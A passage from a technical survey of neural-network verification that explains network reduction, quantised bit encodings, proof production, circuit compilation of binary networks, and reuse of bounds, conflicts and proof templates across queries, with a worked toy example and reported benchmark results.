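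Proofs therefore carry over to the original network, but counterexamples may not. In the toy network, h3 lies between 0 and 5 in the region. Replacing the third neuron with that interval gives

y = −h1 + [0, 5]

with an upper limit of 3. This fails to prove the property, even though the property is true.

The output condition determines how far the method reduces the network. The method, part of the verification tool CORA, first tries a very small network. If its output bounds are too loose to prove the property, the method keeps more neurons and tries again, and in the worst case it uses the original network. For the toy network, it would have to keep the third neuron. The method also never computes detailed sets for the neurons it removes, because it checks each layer with interval arithmetic before processing it.

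The benefit over exact reduction depends on the activation function. Ladner and Althoff tested two networks that classify digits, each with six hidden layers of 200 neurons, allowing pixel changes of up to 0.005. One network used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose outputs approach 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, 24% of its neurons remained, but the method verified only 69% of the images it could verify on the original network. With a tolerance of 0.005, 42% remained and the method verified all of those images.

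On the ReLU network, between 55% and 56% of the neurons remained at every tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.1. Almost all the removed neurons were always off, so deleting them introduced no error, and the tolerance allowed very few further removals.

Image inputs can also be compressed, because neighbouring pixels often have similar values. For one photograph of a truck, the method sorted all 3,072 input values into 21 groups. On a convolutional sigmoid network for digits, compression reduced the number of inputs from 784 to an average of 28 and the average time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

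A network reduced for one region also works for every smaller region inside it, so the solver can reduce it once and then split the inputs. On one property of the aircraft networks, the reduction left 61% of the neurons and cut the time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. An earlier interval method could shrink these networks to ten neurons in total, but Ladner and Althoff report that its output ranges had a radius of up to 10^17, too wide to prove anything.

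For a simulated drone, they reduced the controller for a region somewhat larger than the states the drone had reached after four seconds. The analysis could use the reduced controller in 60% of the remaining steps and went back to the original whenever the drone's possible states left that region.

### Fewer bits in quantised networks

Quantised networks often store numbers with 8 bits instead of 32. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) mentions their use in Tesla's self-driving chip. One way to verify them exactly, including the effects of rounding, is to represent every value as a row of bits and every operation as logic on those bits.

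The encoding needs enough bits for each neuron's largest possible value, so here the bounds determine the number of true/false variables. Suppose the toy network's inputs were whole numbers. The three ReLU outputs can reach 8, 13 and 21 over all valid inputs, which takes 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 bits. In the "far and slow" region, the second output is always zero and the third is at most 5, so 4 + 0 + 3 = 7 bits are enough.

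Henzinger, Lechner and Zikelic use this idea in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021). Their method first computes the range of each value, then removes variables that can take only one value and gives each of the others only as many bits as it needs. It also removes redundant bit operations. Together, these steps made verification more than 1,000 times faster than the existing approach on two benchmarks about small changes to images, but the result doesn't show how much using fewer bits contributed.

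The same paper shows that verifying a quantised network exactly is PSPACE-hard if the property is also written in terms of bits, so savings matter here. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe it is larger than NP.

### What each method preserves

Each of these methods discards something, and this determines which answers still apply to the original network:

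| Method | What it preserves | Answers that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding with the region's bounds | The network's function on the region | Proofs and counterexamples |
| Removing stable neurons (REDNet) | The network's function on the region | Proofs and counterexamples |
| Merging similar neurons | A range that includes the true output | Proofs; counterexamples need checking |
| Shortest sufficient bit rows | The quantised network's exact function on the region | Proofs and counterexamples |
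| Tightening with the output condition | The counterexamples | Proofs and counterexamples, for this output condition only |

Output-based tightening discards the most information about the network. In the previous section, it showed that the third toy neuron is on at every counterexample. A compiler could therefore replace h3 with z3, which turns the score into 3·x2 − 7. At (6, 0), this formula gives −7, while the true score is −4. Both values satisfy the original property, so the difference does not affect that check. But if the designers next ask whether the score ever falls below −5, the formula would give a false violation at (6, 0).

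The compiler should also keep the constraint z3 ≥ 0. This constraint limits the query to inputs where the replacement is exact, so any counterexample the solver finds is real.

For the same reason, Zhong and colleagues identify stable neurons using only bounds that hold on the whole region. A bound that relies on the output condition or on an earlier split could mark an unstable neuron as stable, and the reduced network would then no longer match the original.

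Changing the network itself can speed up verification, but the result is a different function, so the proofs apply only if the designers deploy it in place of the original. Tjeng and colleagues took a digit classifier with one hidden layer and set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of its second-layer weights to zero. The average time per query fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

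### Carrying a proof back to the original network

A certifier who receives a proof about a reduced network has to trust the program that reduced it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes removing that need by dividing the proof into two parts:

1. If the reduced network has no counterexample, then neither does the original.
2. The reduced network has no counterexample.

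Together, they prove the property for the original network. An independent program can check each part separately.

The proposal combines CORA, which merges similar neurons, with Marabou, which can write proofs. Any fast solver can do the initial search for a counterexample, because this step needs no proofs. If the solver finds one, the program checks whether it is real on the original network. If it isn't, the program restores some of the detail it removed and tries again. The tools write the two proofs only after the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

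For part 1, the checker goes through the network layer by layer. It confirms that the remaining weights are unchanged and that each interval equals the removed neurons' weights multiplied by their bounds. It doesn't have to select which neurons to merge, so it can be a simple program and use exact arithmetic.

For part 2, Marabou has to accept an interval as the constant in a neuron's equation. The paper suggests replacing the equation with two inequalities, one for each end of the interval, or adding an extra input that can take any value in the interval. Marabou's proofs grow with the number of splits, so a smaller network should also give a shorter proof.

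This step is easy to get wrong, as the paper's own example shows. Three merged neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, but the constraints for Marabou use the interval from −0.05 to 0.45, which the paper gives elsewhere as the range of the whole output. With that interval, the reduced network's range at the input (1, 1, 1, 1) would exclude the original network's output of 0.2. The mistake is probably only a slip in the text, but in a tool it could lead to a false proof unless a checker recalculated the interval and caught it.

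The proposal dates from June 2025 and describes work in progress, without an implementation or measurements. It covers only CORA's way of merging neurons, so other reductions need their own rules for part 1. For REDNet, a checker would have to confirm that each removed neuron is stable and then repeat the matrix multiplication. In the toy network, two interval sums would be enough to confirm stability. The smallest value of z1 is 2, so the first neuron is always on, and the largest value of z2 is −1, so the second is always off.

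## When does one translation for many properties pay off?

Sharing one translation between many properties pays off if it makes each query cheaper and there are enough queries to recover the initial cost. Suppose the shared work takes S seconds, and each query then takes s seconds. With property-specific compilation, each query takes p seconds, including its own translation. For n queries, the totals are:

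```
one shared translation      S + n·s
separate compilations       n·p
```

If s is smaller than p, the shared translation is more efficient once n exceeds S / (p − s). If s is larger than p, it is less efficient for any number of queries.

### The cost of 10,000 queries

The ablation by Tjeng and colleagues supplies all three numbers for one digit classifier. The shared version computes bounds once for all valid images, and the separate version computes them for each image's own region. For the full set of 10,000 test images, the averages give:

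| | One-off cost | Per image | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate compilations | none | 3.52 s | 9.8 hours |
| Shared bounds | 3,593 s | 57.96 s | 162 hours |

The one-off hour hardly matters here, because sharing takes about 54 seconds longer for each additional image. At the measured timeout rate, it would also leave about 47 images without an answer.

Sharing could save time only if the solving time fell from 56.47 seconds to less than 2.03. Even if solving were as fast as with separate compilations, sharing would save only 1.95 seconds per image, so it would take about 1,840 images to make up for the time spent up front. Sharing would also compare better for a network whose bounds take minutes to compute for each region, provided that the shared bounds did not slow down the search as much as they did here.

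Sharing saves much more time when several properties have the same input region, as the first two aircraft properties do. The separate version spends 3.44 of its 3.52 seconds on bounds, and bounds that depend only on the region are valid for every output condition. Checking ten equally easy properties of one region would take about 35 seconds separately but only about 4 with shared bounds. The real saving might be somewhat smaller, because the solver would have to bound every output that the ten properties use.

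### Listing every piece of the toy network

A more thorough translation can make later queries cheaper instead of slower. The toy alert system is linear on each of six pieces of its input space, and a short table describes it completely:

| | x1 + 2·x2 at most 9 | x1 + 2·x2 above 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 at most 2 | y = 9 − 3·x1 + 3·x2 | y = 5·x2 − 2·x1 |
| x1 − x2 between 2 and 3 | y = 11 − 4·x1 + 4·x2 | y = 2 − 3·x1 + 6·x2 |
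| x1 − x2 at least 3 | y = 2 − x1 + x2 | y = 3·x2 − 7 |

With this table, a solver needs at most six linear programs to check any limit on the score over any box. The "far and slow" region lies in the bottom row, where the two formulas give at most −2 and −1. Suppose the designers also require an alert whenever x1 is at most 2 and x2 is at least 5. That region lies in the top right cell, where the score is at least 21, so this property is also true.

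A network with hundreds of ReLUs usually has far too many pieces to list in a table, so this approach needs a more compact representation.

### Compiling a network into a circuit

Such representations exist for networks whose inputs and neuron outputs are all 0 or 1. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) compiles these networks into logical circuits that can be used to answer many different questions. The weights can be any real numbers, but each neuron applies a step function instead of a ReLU, outputting 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

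One of their examples is a neuron that outputs 1 when

1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

If C is 0, either A or B is enough to reach the threshold. If C is 1, the neuron needs both. The weights therefore reduce to a logical formula:

(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)

To find such formulas automatically, the compiler builds a decision diagram for each neuron. This is a flowchart that tests the inputs in a fixed order and ends at 0 or 1. Paths that lead to the same remaining decision share a node, which keeps the diagram small.

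For a neuron with n inputs and arbitrary weights, the diagram can still need about 2^(n/2) nodes. If the weights and threshold are whole numbers, the size grows at most in proportion to n·W, where W is the sum of their absolute values, because paths with the same running total can merge and whole numbers allow only a limited range of totals. A compiler can round decimal weights and scale them to whole numbers, but each extra digit of precision makes W about ten times larger.

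Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons that take 256 inputs and distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

The compiler then connects the neurons' circuits in the same way as the neurons themselves. The result computes the network's output, but finding an input that produces a given output can still be hard. The compiler therefore rebuilds it, gate by gate, as a sentential decision diagram, a kind of circuit that obeys two useful rules:

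- The parts that feed an "and" never share an input. The solver can therefore look for a solution to each part separately, without any risk that the solutions contradict each other.
- At most one part of an "or" is true at a time. The solver can therefore count solutions by adding, without counting any of them twice.

In the formula above, "not C and (A or B)" has three solutions and "C and A and B" has one, so the neuron outputs 1 for four of its eight possible inputs. The same method works for a whole network, in time proportional to the size of its circuit. Other questions, such as which inputs the network ignores, can be answered in time polynomial in the circuit's size.

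The circuit can become too large during the rebuilding step. Combining two diagrams of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s·t, so the diagram can grow exponentially over a long series of combinations.

For a small image network that tells zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy, the finished circuit had only 5,900 nodes, although there are 2^256 possible images. The researchers used the circuit to show that three white pixels in one image of a zero were enough to guarantee the answer "0". They then filled in the other pixels to make the image look like a one, and the network still answered "0".

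The paper also compares two networks that distinguish ones from twos, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. On average over every possible image, it took 11.77 pixel changes to alter the first network's answer but only 3.62 to alter the second's. An ordinary solver looks for a single counterexample and cannot easily compute such averages.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge, however, that solvers scale better for a single yes/no question. Compilation is worth considering when users have many questions or need to count inputs, as long as the network is simple enough for the circuit to fit in memory.

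### Decision diagrams for one region

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses even simpler networks but still compiles them for one input region at a time. These are binarized networks, in which the weights are also restricted to +1 and −1. A hidden neuron is then on if at least k of its n inputs have the value that raises its weighted sum, and a decision diagram for this rule needs only about k·(n − k) nodes.

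Describing a whole layer requires combining the diagrams of all its neurons, which takes too much computation in wide layers. The tool therefore starts with a diagram of the input region, for example all images that differ from a given one in at most r pixels. For each later layer, it handles only the patterns the previous layer can produce on that region. For an image of 784 pixels and r = 3, the region contains about 80 million of the 2^784 possible images, but its diagram needs only about 2,300 nodes.

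This translation includes the region but not the output condition. The diagrams sort every image in the region by class, so one compilation is enough to check whether any image is misclassified, count those that are, and count how many of them the network mistakes for a 3.

The tool can reuse its existing diagrams when the region changes. To shrink the region, it intersects them with the smaller region. To enlarge it, the tool compiles only the newly added images and merges the results. A user can therefore search for the largest safe r without recompiling everything at each step.

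Zhang and colleagues compiled networks with up to 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, compared with five hidden neurons and 64 inputs for an earlier method that learned the diagram by querying the network. Their exact counting was 5 to 1,340 times faster than an approximate method based on a logic solver. These networks are still tiny by current standards, and neither circuit method applies directly to ReLU networks with continuous inputs.

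### Bounds and conflicts that remain valid

For ordinary ReLU networks, a more modest approach is to reuse some results from one query in the next. Bounds computed for a region also hold for every region inside it, though recomputing them may give tighter ones. For example, when the toy network's region shrinks to distances from 8 to 10 and speeds from 0 to 1, the old bounds of −3 and 5 on z3 still hold, but the tightest bounds are −1 and 3.

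Reusing a smaller region's bounds for a larger region is unsafe. For example, the first neuron is always on in the "far and slow" region but off at (3, 2), which lies outside it.

Solvers can also reuse conflicts. Like the cuts described earlier, conflicts are combinations of neuron states that no counterexample can have. Suppose the solver first searches all valid inputs of the toy network for an alert. When the second and third neurons are both off, the score is −h1, so that combination is a conflict.

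When the solver turns to the "far and slow" property, its bounds show that the first neuron is on and the second is off. The conflict then forces the third neuron on. The score is then at most −1, so the solver proves the property without splitting.

*Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs to keep conflicts short. When the linear constraints in a case contradict each other, some weighted sum of them gives a false statement, such as 0 ≤ −2. This sum is the proof, and the solver can omit from the conflict any neuron whose state the proof does not use. The method works within a single query and was two to three times faster than a similar approach.

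Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, carry conflicts from one query to another. They prove that a conflict remains valid under three conditions:

1. Both queries concern the same network, which is what an "equal-to" declaration in VNN-LIB 2.0 guarantees within one query.
2. The new input region lies inside the old one.
3. Every output that breaks the new condition also breaks the old one.

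Under these conditions, the new query only adds restrictions, and extra restrictions cannot make an impossible combination possible.

The third condition means that conflicts carry over from a strict requirement to a more lenient one. The toy conflict came from the requirement y ≤ 0, so it remains valid for y ≤ 2 but not for the stricter y ≤ −2. At (3.5, 0), the second and third neurons are both off and the score is −1.5, so this point is a counterexample to the stricter requirement. Reusing the conflict would exclude this point and could lead to a false proof.

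### What conflict reuse gained

Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to the solver Marabou. Each new query lists the earlier queries whose conflicts it can safely reuse. Marabou then loads those conflicts into a program for true/false logic, as Davis and Wu do with their implications.

They tested two tasks in which every query has the same output condition and only the region changes:

| Task | Time without reuse | Time with reuse | Solved without | Solved with |
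|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the largest safe pixel change for digit images | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 160 of 1,000 | 185 of 1,000 |
| Checking a spacecraft docking controller by splitting the inputs | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 489 of 491 | 491 of 491 |

The first task is a binary search for the largest pixel change that leaves the classification unaltered. Suppose the solver finds a counterexample for changes of up to 0.08 and then proves the property for changes of up to 0.04. When it next tries 0.06, it can reuse the conflicts from 0.08 but not those from 0.04. The reusable conflicts come from queries where the solver failed to prove the property, because after a successful proof the search moves to larger regions.

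The docking task suits the method better. The solver first tries the whole region for five seconds. If it runs out of time, it cuts the region in half, and both halves inherit all the conflicts found so far. The inherited conflicts ruled out a case or fixed a neuron's state only 1.7 times per task on average, so each use probably saved a lot of searching. The table leaves out 189 queries that needed no splitting, but they took at most five seconds each, so including them would barely change the average speedup of 1.92. Some of the gain may also come from conflicts the solver learned and used within the same query, since the baseline recorded none.

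A third task was to find a set of pixels that is enough to determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. Reuse made little difference to the final result. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that later queries could reuse, and for those images reuse reduced the average set from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. After about the first 20 seconds, however, the solver reached small sets sooner with reuse than without it.

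### Why proof sharing has limits

A solver can also reuse the later part of a proof. In proof sharing, it stores a template, a box of values at some hidden layer for which it has already proved the output condition. For a new query, the solver computes the range of values at that layer. If the range fits inside the template, the property holds and the solver can skip the remaining layers.

In the toy network, one template requires h1 to be at least 5, h2 to equal 0 and h3 to be at most 5, which guarantees a score of at most 0. The hidden values satisfy this template for distances from 8 to 10 and speeds from 0 to 1. For distances from 6 to 7 and speeds from 0 to 0.5, h1 can be as low as 3.5, so the template can't prove the property even though it is true.

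Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, published in August 2026, derive a formula for when templates save time. If a network has L equally expensive layers, the template is at layer k, and a fraction ρ of the queries fit inside it, then

speedup = 1 / (1 + overhead − ρ·(L − k)/L)

The overhead is the time spent creating and checking templates, as a fraction of the normal verification time. If a network has seven layers and 60% of queries fit a template at the second layer, the saving is 0.6 · 5/7, or 43%, so the speedup is at most 1.75. A template at the sixth layer can save at most one-seventh of the time, even if every query fits it.

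Early templates therefore save more, but fewer queries fit them. A template must contain the range of every query it covers, so any neuron that is unstable in one query is also unstable in the template. If 30 queries each have five unstable neurons in a layer, and no two queries share any, a template for all of them has at least 150. Each unstable neuron loosens the bounds on later layers, and with enough of them the solver can no longer prove the output condition for the template.

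The same problem made the shared bounds slow in the 10,000-image calculation. A description wide enough to cover many regions loses the stability each region would have on its own.

Das and colleagues found that the number of neurons that stay stable across related queries usually predicted how often templates fitted. But in some networks for small photographs, most neurons were stable across queries and their ranges still differed too much for a few templates to cover them.

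The main experiments used 750,000 queries per network, spread over ten images, about changes to small sets of pixels. An existing method with one template at each of two fixed layers ranged from a speedup of 1.91 to a slowdown of 14%. FastCert, the new tool, tries templates on 200 sample queries per image and then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses none. Three of the networks show the range:

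| Network | Queries covered, fixed layers | Speedup, fixed layers | Queries covered, FastCert | Speedup, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, large, trained to resist altered patches | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| Digits, trained on adversarial examples | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| Photographs, standard training | 0% | 0.90 | 0% | 0.99 |

Across all the tests, FastCert was on average 1.13 times faster than the fixed method. Where the fixed method slowed verification down, by an average of 10.1%, FastCert slowed it by only 1.6%. With 75,000 queries per image, creating templates adds very little work per query, so a lack of queries doesn't explain the modest gains. The tests also used incomplete solvers, which attempt each proof once, without branch and bound, so there is less work to save on each query.

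### When the network itself changes

Retraining or compressing a network breaks the first condition for reusing conflicts, so the solver has to check each old conflict again. In the toy network, the first two neurons can never both be off because z1 + z2 = 1. If compression changed the constant in z2 from 3 to 1, the sum would be −1 and both could be off. Li and Li shorten each conflict as far as possible, check whether it still holds in the compressed network and search again only where it fails. On aircraft networks with less precise weights, at least 90% of the old conflicts still held in every case, and verification was on average 14.1 times faster than with their own basic solver. On digit networks with 20% of their connections removed, the average speedup was 9.2. However, in about one case in six, fewer than a fifth of the conflicts still held, and three cases ran much slower than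 starting from scratch.
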